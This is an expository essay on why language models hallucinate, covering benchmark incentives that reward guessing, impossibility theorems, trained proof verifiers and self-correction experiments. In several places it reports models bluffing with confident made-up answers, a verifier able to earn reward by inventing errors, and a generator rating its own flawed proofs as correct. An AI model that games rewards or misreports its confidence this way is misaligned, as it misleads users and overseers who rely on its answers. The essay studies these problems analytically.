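A model that encodes the difference between true and false can still state falsehoods. Some are common errors from the training text, but models also make up claims that nobody has written down. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

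They argue that pretraining pushes a base model towards some false statements even if its training text contains none, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of their paper with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Why producing valid text is harder than recognizing it

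The proof compares producing a statement with classifying a given statement as valid or as an error. Producing valid text is at least as hard, because it amounts to classifying every statement the model could have produced. A model that classifies badly will therefore also produce errors, and the proof quantifies how many.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training text comes from a distribution $p$, which contains no errors by assumption. The base model assigns its own probabilities, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that it gives to $E$. To use the model as a classifier, count a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then test it on a mixture, half of it valid text drawn from $p$ and half errors picked at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$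 is the share it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source of the training text.

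The factor of 2 arises because each possible error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model misclassifies it as valid only if it assigns the error a probability above $1/|E|$. The model therefore produces each misclassified error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. The model can also misclassify valid text by giving it a probability below that threshold. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold must be within $\delta$ of the share of real text found there. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

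For example, suppose a model has learned to answer birthday questions with a date but has never seen this person's birthday, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 errors and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. Nothing is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

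A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound, because the model gives a probability of 1 to a reply that never occurs in the source text, which makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and the bound negative. A model can therefore avoid these errors, but only by departing from the statistics of the text it learned from.

Pretraining discourages such departures. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all of those probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But this argument is about base models. Post-training has other objectives, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They reprint a measurement from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions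 matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less well afterwards.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound doesn't show how many facts are like the unknown birthday. Nobody can count the facts that a body of text leaves out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear only once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

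Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first applied this idea to language models, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that receive questions and may abstain. It concerns arbitrary facts, where no pattern links one answer to another. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once among them, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

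$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The paper's example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That figure leaves out the correction terms. With 100 million examples and $\delta$ at zero, they lower it to about 18%, and with a million examples to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so in this simplified setting the bound is nearly exact.

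This explanation fits the fact that models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, which appear in the training text many times, but do make them about people whose birthday appears only in an obituary. It fits invented references less well. Publications are usually listed in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often made them up. In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that a model had invented. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

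They also attribute mistakes in counting letters to a poor fit. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials, probably because it receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning step by step fixed that error, but it can't recover a birthday that the training text doesn't contain. In that case, the model should look it up or say it doesn't know.

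### Why guessing pays

Developers could use post-training to teach models to admit when they don't know something. According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is how the field scores its benchmarks. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none. So guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the guess could be right, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance.

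A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% likely to be right expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should abstain, while one that is 90% likely to be right expects $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ and should answer.

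Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has other models grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with some made-up facts.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini scores nearly five points higher on accuracy alone, but 51 points lower if each wrong answer cancels out a right one.

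RLVR can reward bluffing for the same reason if the checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else.

It is harder to tell how much of the problem these incentives explain. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentives exist, but they don't measure how developers respond to them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, and some developers have begun to count errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues would go further and state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

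### How often models are wrong, and how often they decline

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and withholds the answer if they disagree. Disagreement suggests guessing, because a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three birthdays. The shares of wrong and withheld answers below are calculated from rounded published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

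| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

These error rates don't represent ordinary use, because many of the questions are very obscure. One asks in which years Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. The table does show that lower accuracy doesn't always mean more errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 or Grok 4, but it also made far fewer errors, because it declined a third of the questions. The check reduced errors by about two thirds in the other three models and by a third in Claude. It also reduced the number of correct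 answers from every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

A single "hallucination rate" can therefore mislead. The blog Live in the Future gives second-hand figures for newer models on another benchmark, AA-Omniscience: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the 86% must be a share of the other 43%, which it either got wrong or declined to answer. That means it got about 37% of all the questions wrong and declined about 6%. Calculated this way, the SimpleQA rate for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in the table, would be over 90%, simply because it hardly ever declined.

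The models are also overconfident. Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question, and the models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of one point, stating the rule helped. GPT-5's score rose from 5 out of 100 to 18, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

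Another way to measure calibration is to ask a model how sure it is and compare its confidence with its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% at a time when no model answered even 30% of the questions correctly. Newer models have beaten those scores. Kalai and colleagues also argue that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if all its answers are wrong and as badly calibrated as possible if they are all right, though in the second case it never hallucinates.

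None of these figures comes from testing the same model with and without web search, which could make a large difference on obscure questions. Earlier studies found that search reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but note that standard grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing, and that search doesn't help a model count letters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

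### What the proofs of inevitability assume

According to the same summary, hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. This appears to contradict a well-known theorem. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data.

Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all possible language models, at every stage of their training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ Then define the correct answers, $f$, by the rule

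$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

If model 7 answers "Canberra" to input 7, the correct answer to input 7 is by definition something else. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If we instead define the correct answer to input $s_i$ to differ from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, every model is wrong infinitely often.

The logic is sound, but the proof defines its "correct answers" as whatever the models did not output, not as facts about the world. It does not show that the correct answers in geography or medicine fit that definition. The only property of language models it uses is that a computer can run them, so it also holds for every other program that returns an answer to every input. It would hold for people too, if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers.

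The theorem also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, which leaves no general room for "I don't know", and that the model learns only from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, that the theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to a search engine or a database, and that it doesn't cover mistakes on problems within a model's abilities. Nearly all the hallucinations people complain about are of this last kind. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the broader claim. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would be of little use but would never hallucinate.

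Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that errors are common. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger version of the theorem, then show that the probability of an error can still be as small as one likes. This is possible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If somebody picks the number 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on, the infinitely many numbers above 20 come up about once in a million picks. In the same way, a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that users almost never type. The result requires enough training data of sufficient quality, and because Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the correct answers are structured, it could require far more data than anyone will ever have. It removes the reason to think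 that computability makes hallucination a practical problem, but it doesn't show that the problem will go away.

A later survey, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), adds further limits. One is based on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model made only a finite number of mistakes on this task, adding a table of corrections would produce such an algorithm, so the model must make infinitely many. But the proof assumes that the model must answer either "stops" or "doesn't stop". If it may also abstain, it can answer for the programs it can analyse and decline the rest. The survey also shows that a model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This does limit what a model can know, but it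 doesn't prevent the model from recognizing that a fact is missing.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, not eliminate it, and that human intervention is indispensable. The aim is sensible, but the theorem is a weak reason for it. The theorem also gives little support to premise 4 of the sceptics' argument, that people have to supply the judgement, because it shows only that every model gets some input wrong. A model could do so and still be able to tell true from false, just as a doctor who misses one diagnosis in a thousand can still tell sick people from healthy ones.

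### The charge of indifference to truth

Some critics object less to the errors than to how a model arrives at its answers, right or wrong. In the 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit", the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater used Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as statements made without concern for whether they are true, which differs from lying because a liar tries to hide the truth. They argued that "bullshit" describes a language model's output better than "hallucination" does, because the model is built to produce text that sounds right, whether or not it is true.

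*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which each step leads to another token with a probability learned from text. Developers can change how often the walk takes less probable steps, but nothing in the procedure refers to truth. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, with "no internal symmetry break" between them. On this view, an answer is true only when the probabilities happen to match the facts. Larger models only estimate those probabilities more precisely, and adding search makes a system more convincing without giving it more knowledge.

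A model's outputs all come from one distribution, but that distribution can give true statements a higher probability than false ones. For example, when asked for Australia's capital, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 97% and "Sydney" 2%. This difference is not always a coincidence, since the probes and the experiments on Llama show that models represent many simple facts as true or false and that this affects what they output. Calling the process a random walk also doesn't distinguish models from people, who, as Kalai and colleagues point out, produce one word at a time as well.

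Another explanation is that models are like students in an exam that gives no marks for blank answers. If so, changing the rules should change which questions a model answers, and the questions it had skipped should mostly be ones it couldn't get right. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA fit this well. With no mention of scoring, it declined 63.2% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were right. When told to always make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%, but the share of all questions it got right just rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were correct. A model whose behaviour was indifferent to truth would have skipped questions at random, and its extra guesses would have been right about as often as its other answers.

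The reply answers only part of the charge. A student who confidently makes up answers because a blank earns nothing is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, even if the student knows which parts are made up. SimpleQA can test whether a model's behaviour tracks the truth, but not whether the model cares about it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case about the people who read the answers. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to judge, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer, which is easy to accept without judging it. On SimpleQA, a reader who trusted every answer from GPT-5 would have been wrong nearly half the time.

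## Who or what checks a model's output

Several people and programs can stop a chatbot's false statement before it reaches the reader, who is the last check. Programs and other models now do a growing share of this checking, so premise 4 of the sceptics' argument, that the judgement has to come from people, describes the chatbots of 2023 better than current ones.

### Where judgement enters

The first checks happen before training. Authors leave out claims they don't believe, and editors, referees and critics object to some of the claims that remain. A model trained on the resulting text benefits from this work without redoing it.

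Some of the filtering is never written down, though. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, sent a small group of them a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures and equations, but they chose to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity, a genre that physicists no longer take seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small groups, in conversations that models aren't part of. Physicists also seldom write rebuttals of papers they decide not to read, so the written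 record contains the paper but not their verdict on it.

This argument is strongest for new research claims. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them rejected the link, as the scientific literature does. A model with a search tool can also check several of the physicists' reasons, for example by looking up an author's record or counting how often a journal cites itself. Collins and Thorne concede that models might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but object that a statistical filter would also reject radical new ideas. The physicists run the same risk when they ignore unknown authors, as two of them admitted.

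Collins and Thorne also claim more broadly that many of the models' apparent gains in cleverness come from people writing more down. To test this, they invented a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the last box doubles the chance of winning the car. In the variant, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models recommended switching, while all ten people compared with them considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. But Collins and Thorne had discarded four other human answers, two because they lacked an explanation, and the question doesn't specify which prize the contestant wants. They also expect models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people have discussed it, so a later success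 on it would not count against their claim, and testing the claim again would require a new puzzle.

Developers are the next check after the authors and critics. They choose which text to train on, usually with automatic filters that remove duplicates and spam. Human raters come next, and they can make things worse because, as *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM points out, they may reward an answer without promoting truthfulness. In RLVR an automatic grader replaces the raters, but a program with fixed rules may miss a right answer written in an equivalent form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) therefore combines such a program with a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters, so a model does part of the grading.

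Once the model is in use, the remaining checks come from the model itself, any tools connected to it, and the user. It is often hard for the user to check the output, because people tend to ask questions whose answers they don't know.

### How a verifier's mistakes add up

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 right, and a verifier accepts 90 of those right answers. If the verifier also accepts 20% of the 900 wrong answers, or 180, a third of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 1% of the wrong answers, or 9, about 91% of the accepted answers are right.

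In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

When most answers are wrong, $b$ matters far more than $a$. In the example with $b$ at 20%, a verifier that accepted every right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right only from 33% to 36%. Rejecting a right answer also does less harm than accepting a wrong one if the model can try again.

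Repeating the check can help a lot. If the verifier with the 20% error rate checks each answer three times, and an answer must pass all three, about 73 right answers and 7 wrong ones remain, so again about 91% are right. But this assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent across the three checks. If the same 180 wrong answers pass every time, the extra checks don't help.

### When checking is easier than answering

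Finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. This difference in effort is called the generation-verification gap. It is large for sudoku puzzles, timetables and programs that come with good tests. It is much smaller for a long proof in ordinary language, because the checker has to follow every step and notice what is missing. For an isolated fact there may be no gap. A model without a search tool can't check whether Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July unless it knows the birthday, in which case it could have given the right date itself.

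A check may also cover only part of the question. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a single-author preprint, classifies verifiers by the source of their ground truth and separates correctness from completeness. If the task is to find every solution of $x^2 = 4$ and the model answers 2, substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 is missing. Repeating the substitution wouldn't help, but solving the whole equation would.

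### The first attempts at self-correction

If checking is often easier than answering, a model might improve its answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a separate condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

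| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, every score fell. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. The improvement with the key is weak evidence of self-correction, because the model relied on the key to judge its answers. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so GPT-3.5 would have reached about 88% anyway by picking two of the four remaining options at random whenever it was wrong.

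They also found that majority voting worked better than debate. A single GPT-3.5 answer to the GSM8K problems was right 76.7% of the time. With nine responses per problem, copies of the model debating each other's answers reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among independent answers reached 88.2%. So agreement between the model's answers was a useful sign of correctness, although its critiques at the time were not. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues later used against hallucination relies on the same effect.

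Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans in their tests would have run without errors and reached the goal. They also gave GPT-4 graph-colouring problems, which involve colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and criticising its own answers lowered its score because it passed over correct colourings it had already found.

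They doubted that the generation-verification gap applied to language models. The gap concerns how much work an algorithm needs, which doesn't matter if a model answers by loosely retrieving things it has read. In their view, a model's critiques have no reason to be relevant unless its training includes corrections as well as correct solutions.

In their proposal, LLM-Modulo, the model suggests a plan, external programs test it against the rules of the task, and the model receives a list of faults and tries again. Any plan that passes is correct according to those rules, but the model may never suggest one. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), a shorter statement of the idea, allows human experts to do the checking instead. Communications of the ACM gives Google's AlphaProof as an example of the design, since its proofs must pass Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

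These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, none of which had been trained specifically for checking. Developers have since added such training.

### Training a model to check proofs

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that training against an answer key has two faults. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many proofs don't end in a number. Models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

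To train the first verifier, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to grade a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier then learned to write a critique and predict the grade. If it kept to the required format, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the mathematician's grade and $s'$ the verifier's. Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs the mathematicians graded.

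Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks for correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the errors it listed. The mathematicians therefore graded a set of critiques too, and the team used those grades to train a "meta-verifier", which judges whether the errors in a critique are real and justify the score. After the team added the meta-verifier's score to the reward, the average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier became no more accurate at predicting grades.

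The team next used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first, when this generator had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A correct proof that the generator rates as perfect can now score 1. A worthless proof can still score 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless, but it scores 0 if the generator rates it as perfect.

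As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new graded examples. The team automated the grading by running many checks on each proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm any reported errors. A proof got a low grade if enough confirmed critiques supported that grade, and a 1 if no check found a genuine error. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the grades agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

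For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve fully, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. Huang and colleagues had found this ability missing two years earlier, though this model showed it in a narrower domain and after training specifically for it. Graded proofs and graded critiques are also close to the "corrections data" that Kambhampati and colleagues had asked for.

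*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, gives a better idea of how much human effort such a verifier needs. The team built a training set of 20,904 labelled proofs. They had three commercial and open models judge each proof five times in total, and kept it only if all five judgements agreed. People then checked samples from each batch of proofs that shared a problem source, prompting method and model. The team threw out the whole batch if people and models disagreed too often, as they did in 12 of the 30 batches audited. In the rest, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to grade everything by hand.

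The largest verifier trained on these labels, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 82.4% of 238 human-graded proofs, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had helped to label the training set, scored about 75%. So a model can learn to judge proofs more accurately than some of the models that labeled its training data, if its developers keep only the labels on which those models agree. The advantage may not carry over to other proofs. The smallest verifier, with eight billion parameters, slightly outscored Gemini 2.5 Flash on this test, but on another collection of human-graded proofs it scored 75.7%, while Gemini scored 82.7%.

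Others have reused DeepSeek's method with little change. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies it to a much smaller model from NVIDIA. The first round has 128 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, or 8,192 checks per problem.

NVIDIA's larger system officially took part in the 2026 IMO, again without Lean, other tools or internet access. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system used three versions of the same model: a general one, one with extra reinforcement learning on proofs, and one fine-tuned on proofs and critiques that another model had written. The last two versions each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks.

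Moshkov and colleagues tested this and other rules on 300 proofs. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

| Checks | Rule for acceptance | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 63% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 83% |
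| Last two versions together | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| Last two versions together | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 63% |
| Last two versions together | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 65% |

The strict rule rejects four out of five correct proofs, but it suits a system that can keep searching, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision while an accepted one ends the search. Combining two versions worked because they made partly different mistakes. On its own, the fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them.

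The other two received full marks in all 24 checks, including those by the general version. One had only a minor formal fault, but the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a false conclusion. Voting among these three versions would not have caught the second error.

The figures in the table also depend on three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8), not people, to decide what counted as correct. Their judgments can be compared with those of the competition's official human graders, who marked all six of the system's proofs. The four proofs that the system had unanimously accepted received full marks. NVIDIA's verifier and the three commercial models all gave the other two too much partial credit, and the official graders awarded each one point. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. Checking one company's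 model verifier against another's may therefore miss a mistake that both make.

### Training on text that models wrote

Model output increasingly ends up in training data, where it can also do damage if nothing checks it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for several generations. The later models got worse and worse at predicting real text, and rare content disappeared first. They named this effect model collapse.

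Simple arithmetic explains part of the loss. Suppose a fact makes up one in a million of the sentences a model produces, and the next model trains on a million of those sentences. The chance that the fact appears in none of them is

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 37\%$$

If a fact is missing from the training data, neither the next model nor any later model in the chain can learn it. So the loss is worst for obscure facts, which models already get wrong most often.

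The experiment assumes that each generation discards the human text, which no developer has a reason to do. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping even a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each new batch of generated text to it, and the collapse didn't occur.

Filtering also changes the effect of training on model output. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a model can't improve by training on plans it has approved itself, but that plans which pass a sound external check make good training data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) on two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarizing news. Training on unfiltered model output made performance worse on both. Selecting the output with a verifier,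 even an imperfect one, prevented this. The arithmetic above shows why filtering can help so much. If a model is right 10% of the time, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers reduces the share of wrong answers from 90% to 9% among the answers it accepts. But a filter can only remove text, so it can't restore a rare fact that the model no longer produces.

The fine-tuned version in NVIDIA's system is a recent, large-scale example. Its training set contained 414,890 model-written proofs, revisions and critiques that automatic checks had filtered. On 30 test problems worth a total of 210 points, it earned 70 points from proofs accepted in the first round, while the general version earned 34. After eight rounds of revision, the scores were 165 and 162. The training made early success more likely but barely changed what the system could eventually solve. The comparison also doesn't isolate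 the effect of filtering, because a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the text, and Moshkov and colleagues didn't train a version on the unfiltered output.

### Which tasks have a verifier that isn't a person

Non-human verifiers now exist for a wide range of tasks, but they vary in how much they leave open.

| Task | Available verifier | What the verifier leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a final answer | Comparison with an answer key | Whether the reasoning was sound |
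| Formal proof | A proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem |
| Programming | Running the program against tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Planning under fixed rules | A simulator or plan checker | Whether the rules fit the real situation |
| Proof in ordinary language | Trained models | Errors that all the models miss |
| Questions of fact | Comparison with retrieved sources | Whether the sources are right and complete |
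| Essays, advice, choice of research problem | Models' opinions, with no agreed standard | Most of the judgement |

For the first four tasks, premise 4 is wrong about individual answers, since no person needs to look at them. People still write, or at least approve, the answer keys, theorems, tests and rules. Models can draft these too, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the draft. Yin makes this point about systems in which a model translates a problem into Lean, where a flawless proof can still prove the wrong statement.

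The checking of proofs written in ordinary language has changed most since 2023. People supplied the grades for the first verifiers, then models took over nearly all of the grading while people audited a small sample. Mathematicians can still settle a disputed proof by working through it. Building a verifier this way is harder for medical diagnosis or business strategy, where outcomes may take years to appear and experts may disagree about the cause.

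The physicists' verdict on the fringe paper belongs in the last row of the table. A model could learn to predict which papers experts will ignore, given enough examples. But those examples would record the experts' opinions, so if the professor turned out to be right, a verifier trained on them would have made the same mistake as the physicists.

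## Where a model's goals come from

A verifier checks an answer against a definition of success, and so far people have written nearly all of those definitions. Sutton thinks a system needs a goal before it can know anything, so a language model that gets its goals late in training gets them too late.

### Sutton's argument in order

In the interview with Patel, Sutton relied on the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, a system without goals isn't intelligent, however complicated its behavior. Patel answered that a language model does have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a substantive goal because it doesn't change the world. The model can be right or wrong about the text that comes next, but its prediction doesn't affect that text.

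Sutton argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so what a model absorbs from text can't count as knowledge of what to say. He used this to object to the industry's plan to give a model a "prior" (a reasonable initial belief, open to correction) from text and then train it on experience. An initial belief has to be about some truth, he said, and a language model has no truth to be right or wrong about.

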